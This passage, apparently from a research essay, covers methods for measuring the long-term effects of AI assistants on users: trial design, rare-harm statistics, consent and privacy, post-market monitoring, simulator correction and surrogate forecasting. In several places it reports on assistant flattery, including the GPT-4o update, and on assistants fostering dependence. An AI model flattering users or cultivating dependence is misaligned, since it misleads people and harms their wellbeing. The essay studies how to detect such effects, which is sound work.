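A trial needs rules for individual participants and for the trial as a whole. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. The button is a sensible precaution, but it depends on people recognising harm, and someone who enjoys having a false belief confirmed is unlikely to press it. The example trial would add a short weekly questionnaire about mood and safety, and trained staff would contact anyone whose answers cause concern.

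The researchers should set a limit in advance on mental health emergencies for the whole trial and have an independent committee apply it. Suppose about 1% of people would normally have such an emergency in any three months, or about five people in a group of 470. The committee could pause the trial if ten people in either group had one in that time. A group that the assistant isn't harming has about a 2% chance of reaching that limit. If the assistant tripled the risk, its group would reach the limit about 90% of the time, but if it doubled the risk, the group would reach it slightly less than half the time. A lower limit would detect more harm but cause more false alarms, which is often reasonable when people's safety is at stake.

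Stopping early because an assistant appears better requires stronger evidence. If researchers tested for a difference at five evenly spaced points and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05, the risk of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 14%. The simplest solution is to test for benefit only once, in week 13.

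## What makes field studies hard to run and to trust?

Field studies take months, and developers may replace the model before the results are ready. Most are too small to detect rare harms, and they usually include only people who have agreed to let researchers watch them. These are good reasons not to rely on field studies alone, although better designs can reduce some of the problems.

### Seven weeks in the lead

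The model that is best at the start of a thirteen-week trial will probably have lost its lead by the end. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led this index for almost a year from March 2023, but the 17 models that took the lead after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks.

How often a developer replaces its own models matters more than how often the lead changes, because losing the lead doesn't retire a model and Epoch AI counts even tiny increases in the index as a change of leader. According to the release dates Epoch AI lists, OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026, an average of one every nine weeks. GPT-5.2 came out four weeks after GPT-5.1.

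Approval alone can take longer than that. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' views collected for NIST at three workshops. One participant said that an organisation can take months to approve a study with people, even one exempt from full ethics review.

How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on what it is about.

| Finding | What it concerns | What would make it out of date |
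| --- | --- | --- |
| AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% | The coding tools of early 2025 | Better tools, or programmers who use them better |
| A month with a warm AI made people more interested in AI companionship | A behaviour, which the researchers set directly | Assistants that no longer behave this way, or people who respond differently |
| People often approve of flattery | People | A change in people's tastes |

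A trial that varies a behaviour can therefore outlast the model it used. A developer can estimate a new model's effect in two parts:

effect on users ≈ strength of the behaviour × effect of that behaviour at full strength

Automated tests can measure the strength of the behaviour in each new release, as Kirk and colleagues did for 100 models. Only the effect on people needs a long trial. If full-strength warmth raises interest in companionship by 6 points and a new model is half as warm, the predicted rise is 3 points. This assumes the effect is proportional to warmth, which may be wrong. A more capable model might also be more persuasive at the same level of warmth. The weeks-long trials each used only one base model, so they can't show how well such predictions work. Repeating a trial with a newer model would test this.

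### Three divided by *n*

Suppose a trial has *n* participants and none of them suffers a certain harm. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After a trial of 3,000 people with no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000.

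| Participants | Highest plausible rate if there are no cases | Chance of seeing a harm that strikes one in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 470 | 1 in 157 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a harm that struck one in 100,000 would have affected 5,000 of them. A trial of 3,000 people would almost certainly have missed it.

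Even if one case appeared, researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant had caused it, because people who don't use an assistant also have mental health crises. A trial would need about 2.4 million people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant raises a risk from one to two in 100,000.

Replay and usage logs can cover far more conversations. By the rule of three, 100,000 replayed conversations gave Sheahan and Carroll a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a misbehaviour with a true rate of 0.003%. But they counted bad replies, and a transcript often doesn't show what happened to the person afterwards.

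Reports from doctors, families and users can reveal that a harm exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and databases of AI incidents use different criteria for what to include.

Trials can also look for milder, more common warning signs. If one person in 50 starts losing sleep to late-night conversations, a group of 470 will include about nine such people. Tracking such signs helps only if they tend to precede the serious harm, and a trial of that size can't establish whether they do.

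### Harms that researchers can't try out

Some harms are too serious to test on people, which is one reason researchers use simulated users. Mitchell and colleagues say that even a milder experiment should have safeguards to prevent the model from manipulating participants. These safeguards are necessary, but they can make the assistant in the trial safer than the one people use at home.

One way round this is to remove a harmful behaviour instead of adding it. Researchers can randomly give some users a more protective version of an assistant and leave the others with the version they already use. The trial then makes nobody's assistant worse, and it gives the developer the evidence needed to decide whether to release the protective version. It can't show what an assistant worse than the current one would do. The trial also stops being acceptable once there is good evidence that the current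 version harms people, because the developer should then fix it for everyone.

### People who agree to be watched

Taking part in a study can change how people use an assistant. The repeated questions in the BITE study made one participant warier of the assistant's praise and another more aware of how she used AI, though a third noticed little effect.

In a randomised trial, observation affects both groups, so its effect often cancels out of the comparison, but not if it changes people's response to one assistant more than to the other. Suppose flattery normally makes people rely on an assistant 10 points more, but weekly questions about trust halve this effect. The trial would then find a difference of only 5 points.

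Researchers can check whether earlier survey questions affect the results by having a random subset of participants answer only the final survey. If the difference between assistants is larger in that subset, the earlier questions probably reduced it. This check needs many more people than the main comparison, so a trial of 940 people would detect only a large distortion.

Volunteers also differ from other users. Gebreegziabher and colleagues recruited BITE's eight participants through social media, and all were under 35. Participants had to use Chrome and Gmail on a computer, and the extension missed conversations some of them had on their phones.

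Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the people who take part, but it doesn't make them typical. Suppose an assistant increases dependence by 8 points in heavy users and 1 point in everyone else. If heavy users are 10% of customers but only 2% of participants, the average increase across customers is 1.7 points, but the trial's estimate would be about 1.1. Giving heavy users more weight in the analysis can correct this, but in a trial with 940 participants, the estimate for heavy users would rely on about 19 people. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how attached people already are. METR's second trial had this difficulty with programmers who wouldn't work without AI.

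People who drop out of a study are rarely a random sample either, and someone in a crisis may not answer even if researchers keep surveying people after they leave.

Companies that survey all their users have similar problems. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people are likely to ignore automatic pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

### Getting the data

Companies hold most long-term records of how people use chatbots, and outsiders usually can't study these records. Some of the reasons are legal. Rao and colleagues report that logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and that promises to business customers may prevent sharing. Companies may also prefer to keep unfavourable results to themselves.

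Data donation avoids some of these obstacles. Users download their chat histories and give researchers a copy, preferably without identifying details. Researchers can then follow the same person for months or years, which the privacy rules in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude didn't allow. They can also combine the conversations with questionnaires. However, people choose whether to donate and what to delete beforehand. A student who donates her conversations may also reveal a good deal about her father, who hasn't consented to the study.

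The terms on which people share their conversations also affect the data. WildChat users got free access to the chatbots and agreed that researchers could publish their conversations without identifying details. These terms may discourage people from raising sensitive subjects. They may also attract people who just want to try a chatbot, and in 3% of Sheahan and Carroll's sample the user wrote only a greeting.

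A single consent form doesn't suit a study lasting months, because participants can't know at the start what they will later want to discuss. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend dynamic consent, which researchers renew as the study proceeds. BITE used a version of this. It kept participants' browsing history on their own computers, and when a related email arrived, it asked them to share the relevant history since the original conversation. Participants could refuse each time. This gives them control, but they may withhold data the researchers need.

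Other methods let researchers analyse data without seeing what any individual did. In federated logging, the analysis runs on users' own devices, which send back only summaries. Local differential privacy adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves the device. For example, suppose each device checks whether its user shows a sign of dependence and then tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it reports "yes" or "no" at random. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but researchers can still estimate the total:

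share of "yes" reports = 25% + half the true share

If 30% of reports are "yes", the true share is about 10%. With 3,000 people, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1 point without the noise. If only one person in 1,000 shows a sign, even a margin of 0.1 points would require nearly three million people. This kind of privacy protection makes rare harms even harder to find. It is also harder to maintain in a longitudinal study, because fresh noise added every week averages out and gradually reveals each person's true answer.

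### Is a product test research?

Companies often run experiments without asking users to join a study, as in OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update and Google's three-month test of poor ads. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and they mainly cover studies with federal support or oversight. They therefore usually don't cover a private company that tests a product to inform its own decisions.

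The best defence of this practice is that the company could have released either version to everybody without asking. It seems odd to require consent to give an update to 1% of users but not to give it to all of them. Asking for consent would also bring back the problem of unrepresentative volunteers.

This defence works well for a new button or a faster model. It is much weaker when the company suspects that one version may make people dependent, or when it measures their emotions. Users who confide in an assistant have not agreed to an experiment on how attached they become, and to them such a test is research, whatever the law calls it. A reasonable rule would require more explicit consent as the risk increases. At present, a university team may wait months for permission to run a study that a company can start at once without asking.

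### What regulators ask for after release

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring. Cobalt, a law firm, describes this as a continuing duty to track a system's performance and risks after it goes on the market. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the main rules for these systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates.

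| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as screening job applicants (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. It also requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans. It is less clear when monitoring itself becomes compulsory. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, says that monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents became compulsory for some Annex I systems on 2 August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with FPF's date for those systems.

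These duties should reveal problems such as falling accuracy, malfunctions and serious incidents, but are less likely to reveal gradual changes in users. A company could show that its tool still ranks job applicants accurately without noticing that recruiters have stopped reading the applications. Most general chat assistants and companion chatbots are also not high-risk systems under the Act, although developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, including reporting serious incidents.

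The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026, is non-binding. It draws on the workshops and 87 papers to list gaps in how organisations monitor AI after release. These include too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other, and a limited understanding of how people change their behaviour as they use AI. The report also names the cost of tracking systems over long periods as an obstacle, and says practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies.

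Monitoring could have caught the excessive flattery in the GPT-4o update if OpenAI had chosen to measure it, because flattery is visible in an assistant's replies. To find out whether months of flattery had changed what users wanted, OpenAI would have had to question the same people repeatedly and compare them with people who used a different assistant. A duty to monitor the system's own performance and risks doesn't clearly require the repeated questioning or the comparison.

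## How can simulation and field data be combined?

Developers can use a small set of human results to correct a large set of simulated ones, and they can use early measurements to forecast later outcomes. Both methods work well in other fields, but both still require human participants. The correction makes an estimate more precise only if the simulator predicts individual results fairly well. The forecast can fail if the assistant changes its users in ways the early measurements miss.

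### Correcting the simulator

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 75% of 10,000 tasks with simulated customers. The developer picks another 400 tasks at random from the same pool and runs each one once with the simulator and once with a person. The assistant succeeds in 74% of these tasks with the simulator but 62% with people.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine such results as follows:

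estimate = simulated average on the large set + (human average − simulated average on the pairs)

This gives 75% + (62% − 74%) = 63%. The part in brackets estimates the simulator's error, so the result is right on average however biased the simulator is. The method works only if the paired tasks are typical of the large set and the developer did not use the 400 human results to build the simulator. Zhou and colleagues likewise advise improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and testing it with another.

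The uncertainty of the estimate is:

standard error = √(variance of the paired differences / 400 + variance of the simulated results / 10,000)

The second term is tiny here. The first term depends on how often the simulator and the person get the same result on the same task.

| Correlation between paired results | Pairs with the same result | Standard error, human data alone | With the correction | With a tuned correction |
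| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 326 of 400 | 2.4 points | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.2 | 258 of 400 | 2.4 points | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |

At a correlation of 0.2, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator and report the 62%. With these success rates, the correction helps only when the correlation is above about 0.47.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by giving the simulated data a weight, λ:

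estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the large set − simulated average on the pairs)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The most precise estimate comes from:

λ = covariance of the paired results / [(1 + 400/10,000) × variance of the simulated results]

In the example, a correlation of 0.6 gives a λ of 0.64 and an estimate of 62.6%, while a correlation of 0.2 gives a λ of 0.21 and an estimate of 62.2%. With enough pairs to estimate λ well, the tuned version is essentially never worse than the human data alone. The researchers also compared the methods on satellite estimates of deforestation in the Amazon. When the set without human labels was small, the original correction did worse than the labelled data alone, and the tuned version did better than both.

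The gain is modest unless the simulator is very good. At a correlation of 0.6, the 400 pairs and 10,000 simulated tasks are together about as informative as 612 human tasks. At a correlation of 0.2, they are about as informative as 416. Even an unlimited number of simulated tasks would raise the first figure only to 625. A developer who wants a more precise estimate should therefore collect more pairs or improve the simulator rather than run more simulated tasks.

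Current simulators may not correlate highly with people's individual judgements. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each of their 530 participants in the same experiment. The simulated users recovered the overall ranking of the models, but matched participants' individual judgements far less well than participants' own repeated judgements did. A simulator like this could help a developer choose which assistants to test with people, but would barely reduce the number of people needed.

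Researchers have begun to use the method to evaluate language models. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with automatic scores, using a weight like λ. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for planning such studies, but its case studies use biological and medical data.

A correction applies only to the assistant that people tested and the outcome that was measured. Suppose a new assistant succeeds with 80% of simulated customers. Subtracting the 12-point error found for the old assistant gives 68%, but if the new assistant handles incomplete requests badly, the simulation might overstate its success by 20 points, making its real success rate 60%. Similarly, results from four hundred people acting out errands can't correct a simulator's forecast of how dependent users will be in three months, if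 that is what the developer cares about.

### Forecasting a late outcome

A surrogate index is a prediction of a late outcome from early measurements. The economist Susan Athey and three colleagues developed the method, which technology companies use to estimate the long-term effects of product changes from short experiments. For an assistant, it would work like this:

1. Collect records of past users with both early measurements, such as ratings in the first month, and the late outcome, such as attachment after six months.
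2. Fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and the user's background.
3. Run a one-month trial that randomly assigns people to the old or the new assistant.
4. Use the formula to predict each participant's late outcome, and compare the groups' averages.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's assumptions. The trial must assign assistants at random, and the relationship between early and late measurements must be the same in the trial as in the past records. The most demanding assumption, surrogacy, is that once the early measurements and the person's background are known, knowing which assistant she used would not improve the prediction of the late outcome. This means the assistant's whole effect on that outcome has to show up in the early measurements.

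The month-long trial of a warm AI described earlier shows how this can fail, because people's liking for the warm AI fell while their sadness at parting from it rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past users of ordinary assistants followed this formula:

attachment after six months = 10 + 0.5 × liking

People with a warm assistant rate it 70 in week one and 60 in week four, so the forecast falls from 45 to 40. People with the standard assistant rate it 60 throughout, so their forecast is also 40, and by week four the index shows no difference between the assistants. But warmth also increases attachment in a way the ratings don't capture, and after six months the warm group's attachment is 50.

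Adding an early measure of attachment to the index would help, but perhaps not enough. In the real trial, a two-week measurement would have missed most of the increase in sadness. People also keep using an assistant after a short trial ends, so it can go on affecting them in ways that no early measurement could include.

Past records can also mislead. Lonely people may like an assistant more at first and also become more attached to it later. An index fitted to their records would then attribute the attachment to early liking when it comes from loneliness. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden causes like this can make a change appear to increase people's long-term use of a product when the change actually reduces it.

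### How well have such forecasts worked?

Businesses have had fairly good results using short-term data to forecast long-term effects. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index using more than a month of data gave about the same estimate of an effect on revenue as waiting 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared an index's two-week forecasts at Netflix with results after two months. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also passed at two months. The index identified 65% of all the changes that passed at two months.

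*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, cites a higher figure for 200 Netflix tests, in which the launch decisions at two weeks and two months agreed 95% of the time. Both results can be right because most changes aren't worth launching. If 20 of 200 changes deserve a launch, a platform relying on an index with the accuracy above would launch 13 of them, miss seven and wrongly launch three or four others. About 95% of its decisions would still be right.

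The experts agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. One exception is a change in the quality of content, which may be the closest match to flattery. When Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A one-month test of flattery could be misleading in the same way.

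There are other reasons to be cautious about using an index for assistants. Companies usually stop experiments early when the results are very bad, so they have less evidence on how well an index predicts harm. An index also tends to work only for the kind of change it was built on, so one fitted to changes in an assistant's speed may poorly predict the effects of changes in its warmth. The companies mostly wanted to predict activity or revenue, which can rise when people become dependent. Sigerson and colleagues mention chatbots only as an area where a similar problem may exist, and they conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

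The best early measure is often the late outcome itself, measured sooner, and the experts found this hard to beat. A developer worried about dependence should therefore ask users about it in the first month instead of inferring it from their satisfaction.

### Fitting simulators to people's histories

A simulator that followed users realistically for months could test many more assistants than any field study. To build one, researchers would need records of the same people over time, including:

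- dated conversations, with the version of the assistant that wrote each reply;
- repeated answers about what people want and how they are doing, collected outside the chat;
- important events in their lives;
- random differences in how the assistant treated them, which help separate its effects from everything else.

Such data are scarce. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses survey data instead. Its system, LifeMem, simulates 100 people from Understanding Society, a British study that has repeatedly interviewed the same households. Each simulated person has a searchable list of life events and a small set of model weights, which the researchers updated after each of 15 rounds of interviews. When the system searches the list, an event counts for about 10% less with each round that has passed.

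The researchers compared how answers changed from one round to the next in the simulation and in reality. With the three language models they tried, LifeMem's mismatch was 6% to 14% smaller than that of a simulator with only a fixed profile, so most of the mismatch remained. The measure also covers only the group as a whole, so a simulator could match the number of people who became less satisfied with life but be wrong about which people they were.

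LifeMem doesn't forecast either, because it answers each round's questions using events up to and including that round. A stricter test would split the records by both time and person. For example, researchers could fit a simulator to the first six months of records from 1,500 people and then check it in three ways.

| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same 1,500 people | Used to build the simulator | Can it predict how people it has data on will change? |
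| 500 other people | Does it work for new users? | Can it predict how new users will change? |

The simulator would predict the new users' later months from only their first six months of records. Its predictions should also beat the assumption that nobody changes, since replay had trouble beating a similar assumption. Researchers should check the size of the changes as well as their direction. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) tested 36 models and found that they got the direction of psychological change right, but not its scale or how much a person varies over time. Size matters because, in the earlier example, directness remained the better policy after a small change in the student's taste for flattery, but a large change reversed the result.

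### Implausible lives

A simulator generates each new week of a person's life partly from the weeks it has already generated, so mistakes can build up. If each week has a 2% chance of adding an implausible detail that stays in the record, such as a forgotten job or a second father, 23% of simulated people have at least one such error after thirteen weeks and 65% after a year. Mitchell and colleagues add that the number of ways a person's life could develop grows with time, and that language models then produce unrealistic scenarios.

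A language model's self-reports aren't a reliable check on its behaviour. In *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026), language models played learners with different attention spans. Their self-reports indicated that they were staying in character, but observers saw their behaviour drift. Scripting the conversation with explicit tasks removed up to 97% of the drift.

A simpler remedy is to repeat the person's full profile during the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that this reduces drift, but warns that "stability is not validity" because repetition preserves a wrong profile as well as a right one. Repetition is also awkward for studying change, because if the simulated student is reminded in every session that she dislikes advice, she can never come to want criticism. A simulator has to let people change for plausible reasons while preventing random drift, and telling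 the two apart requires records of real people.

### Records from one assistant

A simulator that predicts one assistant's users well may predict another's poorly, because people's messages are partly reactions to the assistant. Users of an agreeable assistant rarely hear an objection, so their records show little about how they would respond to months of criticism. The clothes-shopping simulators described earlier reacted realistically to an assistant they had not encountered, but only within a single session. A new assistant may also attract different users.

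*SocioVerse2* (2026), which presents a framework for long-running social simulations, notes that none of its reference data fully cover the hypothetical scenarios these simulations are mainly meant to explore. A randomised trial can provide some of the missing evidence. In the flattery trial designed earlier, researchers could fit a simulator to the group with the standard assistant, then register a prediction for the group with the resistant assistant before looking at that group's results. If the prediction is accurate, they have some reason to trust the simulator's predictions for a third assistant that differs in a similar way.

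### Four tests before and after release

It makes sense to simulate first and involve people gradually.

| Test | Question | Result that should stop or reverse the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Does the assistant work in many situations, including ones too dangerous to try on people? | It causes serious harm to any simulated group, or does worse than the old version with several different simulators |
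| Replay | Does it misbehave more often when answering real messages? | A serious misbehaviour becomes much more common, or a new one appears |
| Short trial | How do people respond over a few weeks? | People do clearly worse on something other than approval, or early signs of dependence pass a limit set in advance |
| Long holdback | Do effects grow, fade or reverse over months? | Users of the new assistant become more dependent or do worse than the group that kept the old one |

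The holdback starts at release, so if the result is bad, the developer must restore the old version or fix the new one. For a change to an assistant's personality or memory, the developer should also run a thirteen-week trial before general release. A bug fix for a flight-booking agent probably needs only the first two tests.

A bad result in simulation deserves more weight than a good one. If the assistant encourages a simulated user to stop taking her medication, it wrote that reply even though the user is invented. A good result depends much more on whether the simulated users behave like real ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

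Running four tests also raises the chance of a false alarm, so after an alarm the developer should pause the release and repeat the test with new data. Missed harms are harder to deal with because the tests can all miss the same problem, as OpenAI's did with the GPT-4o update.

The later tests can also improve the earlier ones. Developers can use human results from a short trial to correct the simulator, and holdbacks to check whether early measurements predicted what happened months later. Sigerson and colleagues say that even a few long experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate index, but that learning one from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has measurements. A developer that releases a model every nine weeks could start about six holdbacks a year, which is barely enough for an index with five or six measurements, and each release changes many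 things at once.
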